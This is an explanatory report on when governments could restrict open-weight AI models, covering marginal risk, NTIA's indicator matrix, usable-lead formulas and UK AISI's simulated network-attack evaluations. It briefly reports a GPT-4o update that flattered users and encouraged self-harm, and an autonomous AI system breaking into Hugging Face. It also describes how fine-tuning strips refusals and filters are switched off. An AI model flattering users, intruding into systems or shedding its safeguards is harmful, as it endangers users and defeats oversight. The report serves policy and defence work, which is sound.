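# Leading and lagging indicators for restricting open-weight AI models

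## Open-weight models and why the timing of a warning matters

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays with its developer, and others can use it only through a service the developer controls, such as a chat application. Governments worry mainly about open-weight models near the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) because they may help people attack computer networks or make biological and chemical weapons. A government that might restrict the publication of weights has to decide which evidence would make it act and consider when that evidence will arrive, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

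### What weights are and what publishing them changes

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, a computer runs the model on a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the outputs. This is the expensive part. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are saved as a file. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an online article about the model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, reports that it has 753 billion weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 750 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk, although running the model takes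 far more memory than a home computer has.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This matters little for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model.

*Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes what people can do with a model once its weights are published. They can run it on their own or rented machines without sending data to the developer, share copies, and alter it. They most often alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Hospitals can use it to adapt a model to medical notes, but attackers can also use it to stop a model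 from refusing dangerous requests.

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse, and run separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It loses these protections when it publishes the weights. A user who holds the weights can switch the filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The refusals trained into the weights remain in the published model, but training it on a small number of harmful examples can undo them, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download and run.

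Developers also lose control over updates when they release a model's weights. They can fix a flaw in a closed model by repairing the one copy that everybody uses, but with an open-weight model they can only publish a repaired version and hope that people adopt it. Anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old file.

### Why publication cannot be undone

Two cases show how closed models can be withdrawn after release, which is not possible once a model's weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then returned to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in this way. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign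 nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that complying required it to disable both models abruptly for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls two weeks later and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5. Had the weights been public, the order would not have stopped people from running copies they had already downloaded.

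Access to a model can still be restricted somewhat after its weights are published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but it does not stop determined ones. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control distribution. Very large models are somewhat easier to restrict, since most users have to run them in commercial data centres, which can be put under legal pressure. But there is little time to take any of these steps. By noze's count, GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads on 2 September, within days of its release.

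The date of a warning matters as much as its accuracy. A regulator can wait for better evidence about a closed model and withdraw the model if the evidence turns out badly, although harm may occur in the meantime. An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once it is published. A test result that is right three times out of four and arrives three months before publication can prevent the release, while a perfectly reliable result that arrives a day after publication cannot. Defenders can still use late evidence to learn what to prepare for, and regulators can use it to make decisions about later models.

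Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them once they are released. This favours delaying release when the evidence is uncertain. But delay has drawbacks too, and a government that acts on every early alarm will often be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

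### Marginal risk

A dangerous capability is a reason to restrict an open-weight model only if releasing the model adds risk beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. This added risk is called marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that risks from openness should be assessed this way. NTIA gave a more exact definition, under which a risk is marginal only if it is greater than the risk from each of closed models, other technology such as search engines, and weights that are already public.

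How much a new open-weight model helps attackers depends on what they can already download. Suppose a test contains 100 known software flaws, and a new model can exploit 40 of them. If the best model already available for download can exploit 38, publishing the new one gives attackers 2 more. If the new model had come out a year earlier, when the best available one could exploit 10, it would have given them 30 more. A warning can therefore become outdated when another developer publishes an equally capable model. Evidence that would have justified holding back a model in January may justify very little in December if this has happened in between.

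Closed models complicate the comparison. Even if a closed model exploits 60 of the flaws, the open-weight model may still add risk, because the closed one may refuse most attackers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, an early statement of the approach, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note that a comparison with restricted access must account for how well the restrictions work, and safeguards on hosted models do fail. They also ask what defences exist outside the model. Email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, which limits what a better writing model adds. AI-generated child abuse imagery, by contrast, may overwhelm police resources.

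DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, uses such comparisons in its release policy. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek can release a model after routine checks if it trails the strongest open-weight models in a dangerous field. A model that matches those but trails the best closed models needs further assessment and approval from an internal committee. If a model matches the best closed models in any dangerous field, DeepSeek must establish a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights.

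Judging each release only by what it adds ignores how additions accumulate. In the example of the 100 flaws, a rule might permit any release that adds no more than 5 to the total for the best public model. Six releases in a row, each adding 5, would take attackers from 10 flaws to 40 without breaking the rule, although a single release with the same effect would be blocked. Bengio and colleagues warn of this compounding, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as the latest step. A government could also fix the baseline at a given date, so that each release is judged by the total increase since then. NTIA cautioned that the presence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

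All of this is harder to measure than to define. A count of exploited flaws is a test score, and the number of attacks that follow depends on who the attackers are and how quickly others repair their systems. Tse and colleagues observe that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with the relevant baselines.

### What a mistaken restriction would cost

If the danger turns out to be small, restricting open weights gives up their benefits for little gain. Research is the clearest case, because scientists who study how a model works internally need its weights, and access to its answers is not enough. Casper and colleagues credit the publication of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about a model.

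Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as facing cheaper competitors that customers can adapt and host themselves. Self-hosting matters to hospitals, banks and others that are not allowed to send their data to a third party, and to people without a reliable internet connection. Developers can also adapt the models to languages that large companies neglect.

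Of the benefits of open-weight models, their use in defence is the most closely tied to the risk. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face makes its money from open models and so has an interest in reporting this benefit, but its account is specific, and the company adds that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

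The total size of these benefits is hard to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so it relied on evidence from open-source software, which one econometric study estimates will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that restrictions now threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. That judgement is about present models and could change with the next generation. The marginal reasoning applies to benefits too. If a restriction holds back a model only slightly better than what people can already download, it makes little difference to researchers, defenders or attackers. The hard decisions concern models far ahead of the public ones, which are both the most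 dangerous and the most useful.

### What a restriction could be

The mildest restriction is a delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai did this voluntarily, but a government could require it. A delay is most useful when people spend it fixing those flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects. If a maintainer fixes one before the weights are published, the model can't exploit it on an updated system.

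Staged access goes further. The developer gives the model to vetted partners, then to wider groups, and publishes the weights last or not at all. Z.ai combined staged access with its delay.

A licence would require a developer to get permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any such regime in the United States should protect free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Such a licence differs from the terms of use that developers attach to their models, which are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms forbid.

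The most severe measure is a ban on publishing or exporting models above some level of capability. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that a draft Chinese rule would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and might also limit the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. A government might be unable to enforce a ban, since weights published in one country are soon available in all of them.

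### Leading and lagging indicators

For a gardener with seedlings outdoors in spring, an evening frost forecast is a leading indicator. It comes while there is still time to cover the plants, but it is sometimes wrong, and then the work of covering them is wasted. Blackened leaves the next morning are a lagging indicator. They are certain evidence of frost, but they appear too late to save those seedlings.

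For open-weight models the event that divides the two is publication. A leading indicator is a signal available before the weights that carry the capability are public, and a lagging indicator is available only afterwards. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* uses "leading indicators" in much the same sense, for measures that warn of risks from future open models. The candidates are these:

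- Dangerous-capability tests of closed frontier models can show that a harmful capability exists, often before any open-weight model has it.
- The capability gap, the time an open-weight model takes to reach what a closed one can already do, helps to turn such a finding into an expected date.
- Tests of open-weight models examine the very model in question, and they come early enough only if the testers get it before the public does.
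- Uplift studies are experiments that compare how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without a model's help.
- Misuse incidents are evidence of what people have actually done with a model.
- Training compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model, is measurable before anyone has tested what the model can do.

Whether a signal leads or lags depends on which model the decision concerns. An attack carried out with a published model is a lagging indicator for that model, because other people have already downloaded its weights, but a leading indicator for a stronger successor that the developer has not yet published.

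## How to test whether a signal arrives early enough

In July 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which sets out a scheme for deciding when to restrict open-weight models. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but did not rule out future ones, so it recommended that the government monitor specific risks and prepare to act on them. The scheme lists what to monitor but does not include a way to check whether a warning leaves enough time to act, which can be done with a short calculation using dates.

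### Indicators, thresholds and responses

*Recommendations*, a chapter of NTIA's report, proposes that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act if necessary. Officials would keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose one or more indicators, set a threshold for each one, and list responses that could reduce the risk. Some indicators are technical, such as whether AI systems can act on the world outside the chat window. Others are social, such as how easily people can buy a material needed to make a weapon.

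When an indicator reaches its threshold, the government should consider responding, but no response is automatic. NTIA would restrict access to models only where the marginal risk substantially outweighs the marginal benefit. Many responses don't restrict the model at all. For example, if a model helps people build a dangerous object, the government can control the materials needed to build it.

NTIA also asked the government to track the "policymaking runway", the capability gap between closed and open-weight models, measured as the time it leaves for making policy. In 2024, commenters' estimates ranged from about six months to a year and a half, and Meta told the agency that nobody could give a general figure. NTIA wanted audits of closed models that were ahead of open-weight ones, because their current capabilities help predict what open-weight models will be able to do later. It warned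 that without better monitoring, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released models with the dangerous capability.

### The sample matrix

NTIA illustrated the scheme with the risk that AI models will increase the number of people who can make a weapon. Its two indicators are how much specialised education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and where that person can get the materials. To measure these indicators, evaluators would test leading open-weight and closed models, and experts on the weapon would judge how much the models help, including whether they suggest methods that use materials that are easier to get.

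The two values together pick out a cell in a matrix, and each cell lists options for the responsible agency to consider:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
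| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Option 0 is to do nothing. Option 1 is to restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of models. Option 2 is to restrict specific materials. Option 3 is to add security controls where customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data, such as biological data. These numbers follow the PDF of the report. The web version, NTIA's *Appendix*, numbers the list from 1 but doesn't renumber the matrix, so a reader who looks up the matrix's Option 1 in that list will find "do nothing" instead of "restrict weights".

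Suppose evaluators find that a person with a specialised master's degree can make the weapon with a model's help, using materials from a specialist supplier that no law restricts. The cell reads "1 or 2", so the agency should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If the legislature then requires licences to sell or buy those materials, the case moves to the bottom row, where the master's-degree cell reads "0". The agency no longer has a reason to restrict the weights, even though the model is as capable as before. If a later model can guide a hobbyist through the same work, the cell reads "1", and the agency again has a reason to restrict weights.

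Option 1 does not appear in the doctoral column. This fits the risk NTIA chose, which concerns how many people could make a weapon, because a model that helps only people with doctorates adds few people to that number. NTIA stressed that the entries illustrate a way of deciding and are not recommended thresholds.

The matrix contains no dates. A model that helps people with master's degrees falls in the same cell whether its developer keeps it on private servers, plans to publish it next month, or published it last year. If the model has already been published, it is too late for half of option 1. The matrix can give a government early warning about open-weight models only if evaluators apply it to more capable closed models, or to open-weight models before publication.

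### The usable lead

The usable lead is the time that remains before the weights are public once a government has received a signal and put a measure in force:

**usable lead = date of weights − date of signal − response time**

If evaluators report on 1 March that an unpublished model is dangerous, and its developer plans to publish the weights on 1 August, the government has five months to respond. If it needs three months, its usable lead is two months. If it needs six, its usable lead is minus one month, so the weights come out a month before the measure takes effect. The report is a leading indicator in both cases, but it arrives early enough to prevent publication only in the first.

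A signal from a closed model is harder to date, because the open-weight model that will have the same capability may not exist yet. The capability gap gives an estimate. Start counting on the day when the closed model reaches the capability. An open-weight model reaches it *g* months later, where *g* is the capability gap. Evaluators need *d* months to measure the capability and report it, and the government needs *R* more months to respond. The measure takes effect in month *d* + *R*, so the usable lead *L* is:

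**L = g − d − R**

As a hypothetical example, suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. If measurement takes 1 month and the response takes 3, the usable lead is between 0 and 3 months. If measurement takes 8 months, an open-weight model will have the capability before evaluators finish testing the closed one, and even an immediate government response would be too late.

Cutting a month from testing adds as much usable lead as cutting a month from lawmaking. Planning on the average gap is risky. Suppose the gap *g* is equally likely to fall anywhere from 4 to 7 months, and *d* and *R* add up to 5 months. The average usable lead is then half a month, but there is a one-in-three chance that the weights are released before the measure takes effect. The relevant gap is the one for the specific dangerous capability, and it ends when the first developer anywhere publishes weights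 with that capability.

### Shortening the delays

A government has little control over the gap, but it can shorten the other two terms. It can reduce *d* by testing closed models before their developers release them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it. To test a model at that stage, evaluators need trusted access from the developer and the skill to use it.

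The response time depends heavily on whom the government has to stop. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. Less than two weeks earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. That interval shows how quickly a government can move from voluntary sharing to a ban, but it doesn't measure *R*, which starts at the first evidence of danger. Both companies were American and both models were closed. The US government has no such direct control over a foreign developer that is about to publish weights, and NTIA acknowledged that restrictions depend in large part on agreement between countries.

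Governments can also do much of the work before any signal arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "if-then commitments", promises to have particular measures in place if a tripwire, such as clear evidence of a dangerous new capability, is triggered. Officials who have already drafted the rule and decided who will enforce it only have to confirm that the condition has been met. Apart from the work of designing and running the tests, such a commitment need not slow anyone down until then.

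### Using the time for defence

Lead time can be useful even without a restriction. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues against trying to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities and prefers to make the most of "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes the buffer as the time society has to adapt after someone first demonstrates a capability, usually at high cost. The formula still works, but *R* becomes the time defenders need to repair software or strengthen other protections, which may be much longer than the time a government needs to issue an order.

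*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mathematically models a version of this policy in which a developer gives its model to selected defenders first and publishes the weights after a fixed period. The defenders get a head start only if they finish putting their protections in place before publication and before sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent model another way. Such attackers may steal the weights, train a copy on the closed model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. They will therefore have the capability by the publication date at the latest.

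The model treats both waiting times as random, with a constant chance per unit of time that the wait ends. Let defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year, let attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year, and let the developer wait *τ* years before publishing. The probability that the defenders finish first is then:

**P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

Commey's baseline sets *λ* at 0.95, so attackers take just over a year on average. If defenders take six months on average, *μ* is 2. A three-month window then gives defenders about a 35% chance of a head start, and a six-month window gives them about 52%. Even if the developer never published the weights, the chance would be no more than 68%, because some attackers would find a substitute first. These rates are unmeasured assumptions, but the calculation shows that lengthening the window helps less and less, and that it helps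 only if defenders use the time.

### Too late for one model, early for the next

Suppose a developer publishes a model in January and criminals use it in a serious attack in April. If the government needs three months to respond, a measure can take effect in July, so the usable lead for the January model is minus six months. If the developer plans to publish a stronger successor in October, the same attack gives a usable lead of three months for that model.

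The attack is strong evidence about the first model. It shows that criminals want to use such models and can, and that the existing defences failed at least once. It is weaker evidence about the second model, because it does not show how much more that model would help criminals, which is the marginal risk that matters for the October decision. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers keep monitoring after publication to guide the development of their next systems. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests after any material change in a model's training data, training methods, design or access to tools, because an old result may not hold for the new version.

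### False alarms and misses

Even a signal that arrives in time can be wrong. A false alarm leads a government to restrict a model that would have done little harm, while a miss lets through a model that goes on to do serious harm. Lowering the threshold for restriction reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 would cause serious added harm if their developers published the weights. A test with a low threshold flags 9 of these 10 and 30 of the other 90. With a high threshold, it flags 5 of the 10 and 3 of the other 90. The low threshold prevents 4 misses but causes 27 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

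The same reasoning applies to a decision about one model. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *M* is the harm from a miss and *F* is the harm from a false alarm, restricting the model is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the government should act once the probability passes 10%, even if the model is probably safe. The estimate of *M* has to reflect that publication is permanent.

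*F* depends on the restriction. A weak signal can justify delaying publication by two weeks, because the delay does little harm, but a permanent ban needs far stronger evidence. NTIA also lists the loss of talent and investment to countries with looser rules as a possible harm.

Commey points out that a restriction can hold back defenders longer than it holds back sophisticated attackers. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the restricted model after 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of the sophisticated attackers would have an equivalent model, but only about 50% of the defenders. The restriction would still keep the capability from most unsophisticated attackers, who have few other ways to get it. Commey does not conclude that publishing is better, because the damage unsophisticated attackers could do and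 the permanence of publication can outweigh the harm to defenders. But an estimate of what a restriction achieves should treat defenders and the two kinds of attackers separately.

Some indicators miss models because they measure the wrong property, and lowering the threshold is a poor fix. NTIA gives the example of the US legal definition of powerful "dual-use" models, which counted only models with at least tens of billions of weights. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion, fell below that line but outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on a number of tests. The models used to generate child abuse imagery are smaller still. A threshold low enough to include all of these would also include many harmless models.

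### Acting on forecasts or waiting for shown harm

People who agree on all these drawbacks can still disagree about whether a government should act on a forecast that models will soon become dangerous, a test in which a model shows a dangerous capability, or actual harm. The forecast comes first and is the least certain. In the formula, a forecast made six months before a closed model reaches a capability has a *d* of −6. With a gap of 4 months and a response time of 3, the forecast leaves a usable lead of 7 months, while a test result that took one month would leave none. Harm done with an open-weight model is a lagging indicator for that model, so a government that always waits for harm will be too late to restrict the first dangerous model.

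AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that restrictions should require confident evidence. It says developers should be free to publish powerful models unless a model poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce, and that regulators should weigh proven risks against the benefits. It reasons that many others besides the developer can prevent harm, including banks that block fraudulent payments and companies that control the ingredients of weapons, and that restrictions based on speculation would leave everyone dependent on the few companies that rent out the best models. The commentary also relies on the claim that the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which needs to be checked again for each new generation of models. A year later, Z.ai considered GLM-5.3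 dangerous enough to delay releasing its weights.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, fear that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse. They add that such an incident could turn the public against open models altogether, so supporters of openness also have a reason to want earlier action. They call for shared standards that set stricter release conditions for more capable models. At present each developer judges its own models, and they note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models comparable to OpenAI's gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

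Demands for more evidence can also be a way to avoid regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy served to delay action and protect industry. Although these precedents do not show that anyone who asks for evidence today is acting in bad faith, they support the paper's proposal that the first aim of regulation should be to produce the evidence. Otherwise, a company that does not have to test its models can cite the lack of test results as a reason not to regulate it.

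Much of this dispute is about whether capabilities grow gradually or in jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) holds that large jumps are unusual as long as the inputs to AI development grow steadily. If so, each model gives some warning of the next, and a government can wait to decide about a risk until a weaker model shows the first signs of it. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a warning from the first *International AI Safety Report* that waiting could make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap suddenly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects gradual progress but still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe, though it concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire.

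Testing before release is common ground. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept requiring developers of frontier models to obtain outside evaluations before publishing and share the findings with government institutes, because an early "heads up" makes panicked regulation less likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, but notes that practical obstacles can stop a capability from helping attackers. A demonstrated capability is firmer evidence than a forecast, and it can be observed before the weights are published, unlike harm done with them. It is the best default basis for a decision about weights, provided the evaluations finish early enough to leave time to act. If they don't, decision-makers must either rely on a forecast or go without warning.

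### Why thresholds for open weights might be lower

Tse and colleagues argue that the same test result may call for different decisions depending on how a developer plans to release the model. In the risk management framework that Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote with Z.ai, they propose that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability than a model that stays on its developer's servers.

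Their first reason is that monitoring and filters reduce the risk from a hosted model, so its developer can accept a more capable model than it could if it published the weights and lost those controls. The second is that publication makes the model available to everyone, from amateurs who use ready-made tools to organisations with resources like the developer's own, and the developer can't exclude any of them. Finally, the relevant capability is the most that a skilled group could get from the model with further training, which may be well above what it can do on the day of release.

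A regulator should take care to count this last reason only once when setting the threshold. Suppose a hosted model becomes unacceptable at a score of 60 on some test of dangerous skills. An open-weight model scores 50 as released, but 60 after its evaluators have fine-tuned it to be as harmful as they can make it. The regulator can test the released version against a threshold of 50, or the fine-tuned version against 60. Testing the fine-tuned version against 50 would count the same danger twice. The wider range of users and the loss of monitoring might still justify a threshold somewhat below 60 for the fine-tuned version. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower it should be, and they recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor.

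The framework also has two levels of threshold. "Red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safety measures. A yellow line gains time if capabilities grow steadily. Suppose the red line is at 60 and the best score rises by 5 points a month. The score will reach a yellow line at 45 three months earlier, which adds three months to the usable lead. If the best score jumps from 40 to 65 with a single new model, it crosses both lines on the same day and the yellow line adds no time. A yellow line also produces more false alarms, because some models that pass 45 will never come near 60. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frontier developers' safety frameworks use different buffers between evaluations and thresholds.

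When the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, the developer can release the model in stages, limit downloads to approved users, or offer it through a hosted service while deciding whether to release the weights. A model that crosses a red line stays unpublished until its developer has evaluated it again. If evaluators discover after publication that a model crosses a red line, the only measures left in the framework are those taken by the rest of society.

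Z.ai publishes open weights and helped write the framework, so it has accepted an argument that would restrict its own business. This makes the argument more credible than if it came from a seller of closed models. But the framework leaves the assessment to the developer, and without numbers an outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer has applied a lower threshold or only said that it did.

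Tse and colleagues think the threshold can change, because it also depends on how well a society can withstand misuse. If companies that make DNA to order had to screen every order for dangerous sequences, a model that helps people design a virus would be less of a threat, and a government could reasonably allow a more capable one to be published. Open weights can also help defenders prepare. The threshold could then rise over time, but only if defences improve faster than both the models and attackers' access to them.

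## Dangerous-capability tests of closed frontier models

To work out how much time it has to act, a government needs to know when a closed model first reached a dangerous capability. Dangerous-capability evaluations can show this by testing whether a model can perform tasks that would help cause serious harm. The clearest example so far is a simulated attack on a company network. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, built the simulation to measure how well models can hack without human help. A closed model first completed the attack in April 2026. In July, a model whose developer was about to publish its weights also completed it.

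### Why closed models can forecast open-weight ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed models in the institute's cyber tests since 2023. If that continues, an open-weight model will eventually do what the best closed model does today. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported the institute's warning that open-weight models could soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

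There is also reason to expect the pattern to hold, because attacking a network takes skill at programming, reasoning and carrying out long tasks unaided, which developers want their models to have for ordinary commercial reasons. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports UK AISI's view that hacking ability may be emerging as a by-product of general progress in these skills. If so, the developer of an open-weight model can produce a model with this ability without aiming to. Models from two rival companies gained the same ability within weeks of each other in April, so it is unlikely to depend on one company's secret.

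The forecast also assumes that developers of open-weight models will keep improving them at a similar rate and will still publish the weights when they catch up. Neither is certain. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and the draft Chinese export rule could stop some releases.

How evaluators set up the test matters too. Because people who hold a model's weights can run it without filters, a test of a closed model is a guide to future open-weight models only if the evaluators switch its filters off. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) did so for the US models in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's model-testing body.)

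### The Last Ones

In UK AISI's simulated attack, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines in four sections and tries to steal sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps and 9 milestones.

The model has to survey the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 16 has done less than half the work. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

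Evaluators usually give a model ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model runs commands on a computer with standard hacking tools and reads the results. The evaluators record how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average.

The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no defenders or software for detecting intruders, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also made sure that a route to the data exists. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that a model able to complete the attack can break into small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access to the network. The evaluation could not establish whether such a model would succeed against well-defended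 systems.

### From the first completion to published weights

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI found that it completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed the attack before, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete it. Willison (2026) linked to that result on 30 April and pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack twice as often as the first.

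| Date in 2026 | Event | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| April | UK AISI reports on Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April | First report on GPT-5.5 is public | 2 of 10 |
| May | UK AISI reports on a newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | UK AISI gives an updated figure for GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 without its weights | |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
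| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights | |

By the time of the Kimi K3 report, four publicly released closed models had completed the attack. The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights.

The first Mythos result was public by 20 April at the latest, judging by its place in UK AISI's list of posts. It was therefore public 98 to 111 days before Moonshot's deadline. A government that needed three months to bring a measure into force would have had one to three weeks to spare, and one that needed four months would have been too late.

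In April, however, nobody knew how long the notice would be. UK AISI's internal tests of models from 2025 had put the capability gap at 6 to 10 months, which implied an open-weight completion between October 2026 and February 2027. Even its newer estimate of 4 to 7 months, published in July, would have implied August at the earliest. Kimi K3 succeeded earlier than either estimate implied, probably because the estimates compare typical performance, while a first completion takes only one successful attempt. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6, which came out in February. By that measure it was five months behind, within the newer estimate. Officials who plan around typical performance will tend to expect the first completion later than it happens.

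### What one completion in ten shows

Kimi K3's single completion is weaker evidence than Mythos Preview's three, because a model that rarely succeeds can still succeed once by chance. A model with a 3% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 26% of the time, but three or more times only about 0.3% of the time. Three completions therefore nearly rule out a success rate that low.

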